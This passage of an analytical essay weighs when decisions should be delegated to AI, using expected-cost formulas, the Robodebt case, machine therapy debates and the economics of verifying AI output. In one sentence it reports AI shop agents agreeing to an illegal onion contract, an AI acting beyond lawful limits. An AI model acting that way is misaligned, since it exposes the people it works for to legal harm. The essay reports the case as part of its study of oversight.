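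Lawmakers could deal with the first problem through strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Matthias objects that knowing a machine's average performance is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't establish who is responsible for one. But an average is enough to arrange compensation, because a company that expects to harm one customer in 10,000 can insure itself or put money aside without knowing which customer it will be.

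A victim who receives money still has no one to blame and no person who can explain what they were thinking. That may not matter much to a passenger who is owed $650, but it would probably matter to the family of a patient who died. The responsibility argument is therefore a strong reason to require a deployer that can pay and has to give explanations, but a much weaker reason to involve a person in every case, particularly if she would have as little control as the operators at Three Mile Island.

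### Work that computers should not do however well they do it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that computers should not do certain work even if they became good at it. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how seriously people took it. Some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*.

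One of the two arguments in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* is that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because no one yet knows how to make computers wise. This argument would no longer apply if someone found a way.

The other argument applies however capable computers become. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeats that he sees no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he argues that its experiences would differ from a person's, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. He fears that a patient in machine therapy would come to see herself as a mere object, and that the practice would spread an image of humanity that greatly damages human culture. He notes that brain surgery also "cured" some mental disorders, but did terrible harm to the patients.

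John McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that such surgery cures nobody if it destroys essential parts of the personality. On this view, a proper test of machine therapy would check for that kind of damage. He asked what could be immoral about a psychiatric program whose makers tested its benefits and side effects as carefully as medicine requires. He also pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world similar to other people's, despite having very different experiences. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, and he was not defending any existing program.

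John McCarthy is right about the effect on patients, which researchers could test by randomly assigning people to human or machine therapists and later asking them how they see themselves. Such a trial could not measure the effect on culture, because both groups live in the same culture. Anyone who accepts Weizenbaum's argument about culture must rely on a forecast and a view of what makes human life valuable.

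Adding a reviewer would not answer his objection either, because the patient would still be confiding in a machine even if a psychiatrist approved every sentence before the program sent it. His objection is strongest when the relationship is part of the service, as in therapy, which was one of the few occupations that participants in the Harvard survey wanted to keep human even if AI did the work better. It is much weaker for a prescription renewal that a clinician would otherwise approve from a queue.

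### Does AI now supply judgement too?

Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that, for him, deciding is a computation that someone could program, while choosing requires judgement, which can take account of things such as emotions.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb similarly distinguish prediction from judgement in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, and judgement as working out how much each possible outcome matters. They argue that as AI makes prediction cheaper, human judgement becomes more valuable.

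A simplified prescription renewal needs both. Let p be the chance that renewing the drug seriously harms the patient, H how bad that harm would be, and B the benefit of continued treatment if all goes well. Renewing is better than refusing if

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, the system should renew only when the risk is below 1%. If it would be 999 times as bad, the limit falls to 0.1%. An AI can estimate the risk from medical data, but those data don't determine how bad the harm is relative to the benefit.

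A language model can nevertheless suggest a figure and give reasons for it. Luna, the AI shop manager, decided by itself how much lateness should lead to a formal warning. Autor and Manyika call AI the first machine that can make "high-stakes, one-off expert decisions at scale", including decisions with no single right answer. Agrawal and colleagues also recognised that a machine could learn to predict a person's judgement by observing enough of her decisions. AI can therefore do much of what they call judgement, though not always well. When Claude Fable 5 predicted which research proposals experts preferred, it did only slightly better than guessing.

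But even perfect prediction would not determine whose judgement should count. The patient, her physician and her insurer may each weigh the harm and the benefit differently. Even if a model predicted all three judgements correctly, someone would still have to choose which one it should use. Doctronic would be making such a choice if it tuned its system to approve more renewals. Anyone who lets the AI choose is also making a decision, which is to accept the AI's priorities.

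People therefore need to keep the authority to set priorities, but they don't have to exercise it case by case. A medical board could set a drug's risk limit once and apply it to 100,000 renewals. This doesn't work for decisions that depend on one person's values. A cancer patient may have to choose between a longer life and milder side effects, and no board can decide in advance which she should prefer.

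### Tools for experts or replacements for them

Economists and entrepreneurs also disagree about what AI developers should build. Autor and Manyika distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, which replace their user's expertise, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useless without it. An automation tool has to work almost perfectly, while a collaboration tool only has to improve its user's work. Autor and Manyika argue that a tool that almost automates a job may be worse than a collaboration tool, because the expert becomes an emergency backup who is out of practice.

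An automatic system can land an aircraft, or the pilot can do it with a head-up display, which projects flight data into her line of sight. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots use the display. A General Motors factory that opened in Michigan in 1984 has been cited as an example of premature automation. It was supposed to need hardly any people, but the robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. The company closed the plant in 1992.

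Autor and Manyika accept that full automation is better for some things, such as lifts. The disagreement is about which tasks are ready for it. In August 2025 they expected AI not to be ready to replace experts for most of the next decade. That already looks too cautious for finding mathematical proofs, but reasonable so far for freelance design. They also require automation to be nearly perfect, which is too strict for work that a machine can check reliably, as Lean does with proofs.

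Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think in *The future of AI is already written* that the choice between the two kinds of tool is an illusion. They founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate all work. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu previously co-founded the research group Epoch AI.

Barnett and colleagues start from the history of invention. Technologies tend to appear once their prerequisites exist, often in several places at once. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues add that societies have never managed to give up a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons. Full automation would have such advantages because people would no longer limit output. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still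 has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. They conclude that full automation is inevitable, and they also think it desirable because it would bring material abundance and cures that could greatly extend people's lives.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people have steered technology before. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels. He also considers the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology a society failed to develop offered no decisive advantage. His argument that Mechanize would not need to recruit anyone if automation were inevitable is less convincing, because people can reasonably want to speed up something that would happen anyway.

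A bigger problem for Barnett and colleagues is that little follows from their conclusion. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and Utah's phases and California's rule on insurance refusals require no more than that. Someone could believe that machines will eventually do every job and still think that an insurer should not let a machine refuse claims this year.

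### The strongest case for removing people

The best argument for removing people is that their involvement already does harm, because they are expensive, slow, scarce and fallible. This argument doesn't depend on predictions about the whole economy.

Access is the most persuasive part of the case for removing people. Suppose 10,000 patients in a region need a prescription renewed each year, but physicians have time for only 6,000. Suppose also that serious harm comes to one in 100 patients who go without the drug, one in 1,000 whose renewal a physician reviews, and one in 500 whose renewal an AI handles alone.

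| Arrangement | Patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|
| A physician reviews every renewal, and 4,000 patients go without | 6 + 40 = 46 |
| The AI handles all 10,000 alone | 20 |
| Physicians review 6,000, and the AI handles the other 4,000 alone | 6 + 8 = 14 |

Removing the physicians prevents more than half of the harm, even though the AI is twice as dangerous per renewal. A rule that always requires a physician would look safe only because nobody counts the patients it leaves out. But the third arrangement is better still, so the argument justifies running the process without people only where none are available. The argument also depends on accurate numbers. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 renewals without serious harm to be reasonably confident that the AI's rate of serious harm is no higher than one in 500.

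**Cost** affects access as well, because people who can't afford an appointment may be able to afford a $4 renewal. The danger is that a health system introduces the AI for patients without a physician and then uses it for everyone else to save money. The organisation keeps the savings, while its patients or customers suffer most of the harm from the AI's errors unless the law makes the organisation pay for it.

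**Speed** sometimes makes human approval impossible. Matthias gives the example of a computer that controls 16 lifts in a 90-storey building, where no person could follow the decisions in real time. In other cases, the delay caused by human review is valuable. The officers who checked the missile warnings in 1980 needed time to compare one system with another, and a faster response could have started a war.

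**Human error** is the argument for removing people that technical progress strengthens most. Autor and Manyika, who favour collaboration, point out that patients do worse after surgery on Fridays than on other days, and that test-takers are more likely to get a question wrong if it comes late in the test. In medical imaging, a human reviewer can make the AI's answers worse. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person working either alone or with the machine's help, keeping the person means accepting avoidable mistakes.

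The best reply is that an average doesn't show how errors are distributed. A thousand tired clerks make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. A single system repeats the same mistake in every similar case, as Robodebt did. An operator could correct that mistake everywhere at once, which is an advantage over the clerks, but only if someone notices it and has the power to act.

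### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Most of these disputes are partly about facts and partly about values.

| Dispute | Evidence could show | Evidence could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | How often agents cause harm with and without human approval | How much extra risk their usefulness justifies |
| Responsibility | Whether victims receive compensation | Whether compensation is enough when nobody is to blame |
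| Machine therapy | Whether patients recover and how they see themselves | Whether some relationships ought to be between people |
| Judgement | How well AI predicts what people care about | Whose priorities should count |
| Collaboration or automation | Which tasks people and AI do better together | Whether work matters apart from its results and its pay |

Mechanize's claim that full automation is desirable depends partly on a factual question, how much growth it would bring, and partly on a value judgement. When asked whether it was ethical to automate all labour, Barnett replied that a much wealthier society "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*. This value judgement is controversial because a society can become richer on average while the people who lost their jobs become poorer.

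Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, so people also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Mitchell and colleagues worry more about releasing a harmful system, and want better ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. Barnett and colleagues worry more that delaying a helpful system could leave patients without cures.

Even with complete evidence, not everyone would want the same rule, because some people have more to gain than others. A patient in Utah who has a good doctor gains little from unreviewed prescription renewals, while one who can't find a doctor may gain a great deal.

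## What separates the cases: criteria for delegation

The same prescription renewal can call for different arrangements depending on whether the patient has a doctor, so a rule for a whole profession will often be wrong. It is more useful to take one kind of case at a time and compare the work each arrangement involves and the consequences of its mistakes.

### The expected cost of a case

An insurer can have a claims handler settle a claim, let AI settle it alone, or have a handler review the AI's decision before any money goes out. The expected cost per claim is:

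- **Person alone:** cH + pH × L
- **AI alone:** cA + pA × L
- **AI with review:** cA + cV + pA × (1 − d) × L

Here cH, cA and cV are the costs of the person's work, the AI's work and the review. The chances of an error are pH for the person and pA for the AI. L is the loss an error causes, and d is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches.

Suppose a handler costs $60 per claim and gets 3% wrong, the AI costs $2 and gets 5% wrong, and a review costs $20.

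| Loss from an error | Person alone | AI alone | AI with review, d = 60% | AI with review, d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $66 | **$12** | $26 | $29 |
| $1,000 | $90 | $52 | **$42** | $57 |
| $10,000 | $360 | $502 | **$222** | $372 |

When an error costs $200, AI alone is cheapest even though it makes more mistakes than the handler, because a $20 review prevents only $6 of losses. At $1,000 the same review prevents $30. Adding a review to the AI's work pays when

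pA × d × L > cV

Review by someone who catches 60% of errors beats AI alone when L is above about $667. If the reviewer catches only 30%, L has to be above about $1,333, so AI alone beats weak review when L is $1,000.

Weak review can also make it better to have the handler work alone. If the reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors, 2% of claims still go wrong, compared with 3% for the handler, so the handler working alone is never the cheapest option. If she catches only 30%, 3.5% go wrong. AI with review still saves $38 of work per claim, but the extra 0.5 percentage points of errors cost more than that once L exceeds $7,600.

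The numbers are invented, and a real insurer could easily get two of them wrong. One is cA, which covers much more than the fee for using the model. IT-Online's *New playbook needed to unlock the value of AI agents* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation from a report by The Conference Board, a business research group. Model use made up only 9.4% of an agent's monthly running cost, and the rest included data, maintenance and supervision. If the $2 were only the model fee, the full cost at that ratio would be about $21, though part of that would be supervision, which the formula counts under cV.

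The other is d, which an insurer can only guess unless it tests its reviewers. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent that the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option or another. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. This suggests that reviewers will rarely overrule an AI on matters of judgement, but it doesn't measure d, because the questions had more than one reasonable answer and following the agent wasn't an error.

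Catching more errors also takes more time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less. An insurer that wants a high d should therefore expect a high cV.

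It doesn't have to treat all claims alike, though. Suppose an error costs $200 in nine claims out of ten and $10,000 in the tenth. Leaving everything to the AI costs $61 per claim on average, and having the better reviewer check everything costs about $46. If she checks only the large claims, the average falls to $33. Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming and their co-authors take a similar view, according to MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. They want companies to choose from a continuum between no automation and full automation.

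### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also reject correct decisions. Suppose the better reviewer rejects 10% of the AI's correct decisions, and a handler redoes every rejected claim for $60 and gets it right. When an error costs $1,000, this raises the cost of AI with review from $42 to $49.50. If she rejects 20%, the cost is $55.20, and the insurer would do better without review.

Extreme losses can also be missed when looking only at averages. A 5% chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million both have an expected cost of $50, but a small firm could survive losing $1,000 and not $50 million. If the loss is someone's death, no later saving makes up for it.

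In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four language models score 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them and how bad a failure would be. A risk of serious litigation caps an activity's automation score at 0.3, however capable the AI is, and a risk of injury or death reduces it to zero. Managers they interviewed also saw these as hard limits, not just as higher levels of the same risk.

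Hard limits make sense when nobody knows how often the AI fails, but an absolute veto goes too far. It is based on how bad a failure would be, regardless of how likely it is, and it leaves out the deaths that happen when people do the work or when nobody does. Under such a veto, no AI could ever clear a mammogram by itself, even if it missed fewer cancers than radiologists do. The risk scores are also questionable, since they come from small models that are much less capable than current ones.

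The formula also assumes that whoever chooses the arrangement pays for the mistakes. Suppose a wrong decision costs $1,000, of which the insurer loses only $100 and the householder loses the rest. AI alone then costs the insurer $7 per claim and AI with review costs it $24, so it drops the review. That choice makes each claim $10 more expensive when the householder's losses are included. Robodebt had an even worse incentive, because a wrong debt that someone paid looked like a saving in the government's budget. Making deployers pay for the harm they cause would bring the L they use closer to the full loss.

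### One fault in every copy

The formula's most serious flaw is that it treats errors as independent. If each of 10,000 claims has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the number of errors will almost certainly be between 450 and 550. But if there is a 5% chance that the system has a fault affecting every claim, there will be either no errors or 10,000. The expected number is 500 in both cases. An insurer can budget for 500 scattered mistakes, but 10,000 at once could bankrupt it and overwhelm its appeals staff.

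Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, with Robodebt close to the second.

Checkers can share faults too. Two independent checkers that each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84%, because the second finds 60% of what the first missed. If they have the same blind spots, they will together catch only 60%. A company that pays for two AI checkers built on the same model may therefore catch few more errors than it would with one.

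After fixing a common fault, an organisation must still find the people it has already harmed. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) shows how this can fail. In an experiment with credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal. AI providers update their models on their own schedule, so a bank may lose the ability to explain last year's decisions even if it has changed nothing itself.

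Han wants organisations to reauthorise a system whenever the model, the arrangement of its agents or the evidence they keep changes materially. This seems right, because pA and d are also specific to one version. Han also suggests that firms with the same provider could fail together, but did not test this.

### The eight cases compared

The formula and its gaps lead to six criteria. An error's cost and reversibility determine L, and the cost of verification is cV. An organisation can estimate pA and d only if it gets good feedback. Who bears the harm affects whether the organisation uses the true L. Whether success is a matter of fact or preference determines who can call a result wrong.

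| Decision | Cost of an error | Can someone undo it? | Cost of checking | Feedback | Who bears the harm | Fact or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock for a shop | Usually small | Mostly, by selling or returning it | Low | Good, from sales | The owner | Both |
| Delivering a freelance design | The fee, or more if someone builds from it | Yes, until someone uses it | High | Slow for hidden faults | The client | Both |
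| Releasing security software | From trivial to very large | Bugs yes, leaked data no | High | Fast for crashes, slow for security holes | Customers | Mostly fact |
| Proving a stated theorem | Small, if Lean checks it before anyone relies on it | Yes | Very low once in Lean | Immediate | Mathematicians who rely on it | Fact |
| Renewing a prescription | Usually small, occasionally fatal | Sometimes | Moderate | Slow and incomplete | The patient | Fact, plus a weighing of risks |
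| Clearing a scan as healthy | Possibly fatal | Often not | Moderate | Takes months or years | The patient | Fact |
| Interviewing a job applicant | A lost chance of a job | Yes, with a second call | Low, from the recording | Poor for rejected applicants | Mostly the applicant | Both |
| Raising a welfare debt | Thousands of dollars and distress | The money yes, the distress no | Moderate per file, very high at scale | Good, but officials ignored it | The recipient | Fact |

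Each row covers a single decision because whole jobs are too varied to rate. Dismissing the shop's staff, choosing which theorem to prove and deciding whom to hire would each rate worse than the decision listed from the same case. Proving a theorem is the hardest of the tasks for people but rates best, while dividing an income by 26 is the easiest and was part of the case that did the most damage.

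Being able to reverse a decision helps little if nobody notices the mistake. Suppose an AI wrongly cuts a carer's benefit, and each week without the money does her $100 of harm. If she gets the decision corrected within two weeks, L is about $200, and on the insurer's numbers AI alone would be the cheapest arrangement. If the correction takes a year, L is $5,200 and a good reviewer is well worth paying for. An agency can therefore make unreviewed decisions safer by speeding up its appeals, as long as the people affected know they can appeal.

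Clearing scans does badly on four of the criteria, yet it is one of the few decisions here for which companies sell a fully autonomous system. Evidence gathered before launch can justify this. A hospital can run the software on thousands of old scans from patients whose later health it knows, to learn the error rate without waiting years for feedback. Security software has no comparable archive, because each new program has its own faults.

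When a task depends on preference, as with a logo, the client may be the only person who can say whether the result is right. AI can still do the whole job if she reviews the result and can reject it. Her review is enough for colour and style, which she can judge at a glance, but not for a fault inside a 3D model, which is a matter of fact that she may lack the skill to find.

### How other frameworks choose

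*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists eleven task characteristics that matter for delegation. Four of them match columns in the table: criticality (how bad failure would be), verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity. The others are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources and permissions needed, legal or ethical constraints, and contextuality (how much background information the task requires and how sensitive that information is).

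Tomašev and colleagues think highly verifiable tasks, such as mathematical proofs, can be delegated even to an untrusted agent. Open-ended research needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider, call for tighter limits on the agent's authority. They also note that monitoring a high-consequence task can cost so much that using a person is cheaper, as happens to the insurer when review is weak and errors are expensive.

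Unlike the formula, their framework covers agents that delegate to other agents. If agent A passes a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, a small misunderstanding can spread down the chain because each agent follows any instruction that breaks no explicit rule. Under the framework, agents would stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous. This could have helped Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive before they agreed to the illegal onion contract.

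Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), at Australia's national science agency, give almost the opposite advice about difficult work. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* reviews earlier research to help organisations choose between full automation, AI that advises a person, and back-and-forth collaboration. The researchers favour keeping people involved when a task is complex, variable or uncertain, or depends on knowledge that experts have never written down. Having to repeat the task on a large scale counts in favour of automation.

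By those criteria, mathematical research looks like a poor candidate for automation and Robodebt's arithmetic a good one, although the high stakes would have counted against Robodebt. Irons and colleagues don't list verifiability or reversibility as separate criteria. Evidence from 2026 favours DeepMind's approach here, since a reliable check can matter more than the task's complexity. Complexity is still a useful warning when there is no such check, because it makes an AI's errors harder for people to find and correct.

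However, the Australian criteria include whether workers need to keep the skill, which is missing from DeepMind's eleven characteristics. If they do, Irons and colleagues advise against full automation even when the AI performs well.

*Automating Knowledge Work* (Society Speaks, 2026) notes that RAND, an American research organisation, published a framework in May 2026 for deciding when and how to use AI for knowledge tasks. RAND's work and DeepMind's differ most sharply on the meaning of reversibility. For DeepMind, a task is reversible if someone can undo its effects. A separate RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), advises organisations to assess whether they could return to human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

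A process can meet DeepMind's standard and fail RAND's. An insurer may be able to correct any single payment within a day, but if it has dismissed its claims handlers, it can't stop using the AI when a serious fault appears. The insurer needs both kinds of reversibility, but the formula includes only the first because it applies to one claim at a time.

### The economics of verification

In the table, the cost of checking ranges from almost nothing, for a formal proof, to more than many organisations would pay, for security software. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this cost. They argue that the important line is now between work whose results someone can measure and work whose results nobody can, rather than between routine and non-routine work. AI can learn to do anything with a measurable result, however much skill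 it used to take.

They then compare two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls slowly, because it depends on people's time and on how long the consequences take to appear. The two costs together give four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
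| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Lean-checked proofs belong in the safe industrial zone. Detailed 3D models are closer to the artisan zone, since a professional can check them but AI can't yet make them well. Choosing which research questions will matter is probably in the tacit zone.

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone, where a company can produce a great deal at almost no cost and competition pushes it to release work that nobody has checked. The company keeps the profit, while much of the harm falls on others. Robodebt shows that a process can enter this zone just by growing. The software flagged files faster than the department could afford to investigate them.

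In simplified notation, their model of useful labour is:

E = N^(1−α) × (M + s × A)^α, with α between 0 and 1

M is the time people spend on measurable work, and A is the work of AI agents. N is people's capacity for unmeasured work, such as setting goals and checking results. The equation has the same form as the 2003 equation of Autor, Levy and Murnane, but adds s, the share of the agents' work that people can verify. If agents double their output from 100 units to 200 while s falls from 50% to 25%, the economy gains nothing, because only the 50 verifiable units count in both cases.

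The equation undervalues unverified work. The insurer did best by leaving $200 claims unchecked, because work that is right 95% of the time is valuable even when nobody knows which 5% is wrong. But leaving claims unchecked is a sound decision only if someone has measured the accuracy rate.

### Must verification stay scarce?

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what agents can do and what people have the resources to verify to keep widening. This is partly true by definition, because their framework reclassifies a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns it into an automatic test. What remains under verification is therefore always work that machines can't do, but the definition doesn't establish how much of that work there will be.

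Experience in mathematics suggests that the human work of checking can shrink a great deal. Lean checked the logic of the Yang-Mills proof, so the physicists who examined it could concentrate on what the theorem stated. That still takes human expertise, but it is far less work than checking the whole proof.

Sampling is also more useful than the theory implies. By the rule of three, an auditor who examines 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no serious errors can be reasonably confident that the serious error rate is below one in 1,000. The required sample is the same size whether the system makes 100,000 decisions or 100 million, so output can grow a thousandfold without more auditors.

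Sampling works only if the auditor can recognise an error, and a new version of the model may require a new sample. Sampling also doesn't prevent harm from mistakes outside the sample. If one error in 1,000 is intolerable, as it would be for software that controls a nuclear plant, someone has to check much more than a sample or prevent the AI from causing the harm.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to do the checking instead creates false confidence, because the agent and its AI auditor are likely to miss the same things. The automated judge that rated freelance projects too generously fits this warning. The warning applies less to checks that differ in kind from the work itself, such as Lean for a proof or a time clock for a shop's staff.

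Verification therefore seems likely to stay scarce where an expert takes a long time to recognise a fault, or where the fault does its damage before anyone could find it. Elsewhere, how scarce it is depends on investment. Catalini and colleagues themselves list remedies, including tools that summarise an agent's behaviour so that an expert can follow it, and AI systems that become more cautious when oversight weakens.

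### Where future checkers will learn

Experts usually learn to check work by doing that work themselves. A junior claims handler who has settled hundreds of simple claims starts to notice when a photograph doesn't match the story. But according to the formula, an insurer should automate simple claims first, because an error costs little. Automation then makes experienced checkers more important while removing the work that would have trained their successors, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop".

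There are some early signs of this. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew where it mostly assists them. RAND's *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026) includes interviews about medical coding, which is translating patients' records into standard codes. AI has taken over simpler tasks that new coders used to learn on, which threatens an already weak training system.

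The same dissertation found that employment grew faster between 2005 and 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI. This is consistent with the findings on young workers, because most of the period came before today's language models, and an occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

Higher pay might solve part of the problem. According to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), automation that removes an occupation's simpler tasks displaces less expert workers and raises the pay of the experts who remain. Higher pay should attract newcomers, but newcomers still need somewhere to practise, and a company has little reason to pay them for work that software does much faster.

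Waiting for a shortage of skilled workers could be expensive, so Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, argues that governments should maintain a reserve of people trained for essential work. Price gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that introductory courses rarely teach although many government systems still depend on it. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Those programmers had done the job before, but if a generation never does a job because AI does it, there will be no experienced retirees to call.

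Existing experts may need practice too. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, describes "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of judgement that early efficiency gains concealed. The DeepMind researchers propose that AI systems occasionally give people tasks the AI could do itself, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. Catalini and colleagues put more hope in simulated practice. This could work well in radiology, where a trainee can read thousands of old scans and immediately learn whether she was right. It would be harder where nobody has recorded which decisions were correct.

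Keeping some real work for trainees may cost less than training nobody. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year in which an error costs $1,000, and gives 500 of them to trainees. If the trainees are as fast and accurate as its other handlers (probably too generous), each of these claims costs $90 instead of $42, which adds $24,000 a year. If the insurer trains nobody and its reviewers eventually catch only 30% of errors instead of 60%, its cheapest option becomes AI alone at $52 per claim, which is $100,000 a year more than it pays now. On these numbers the training is worth the money, but the insurer pays for it years before it benefits, and a competitor can hire the trainees as soon as they are good.
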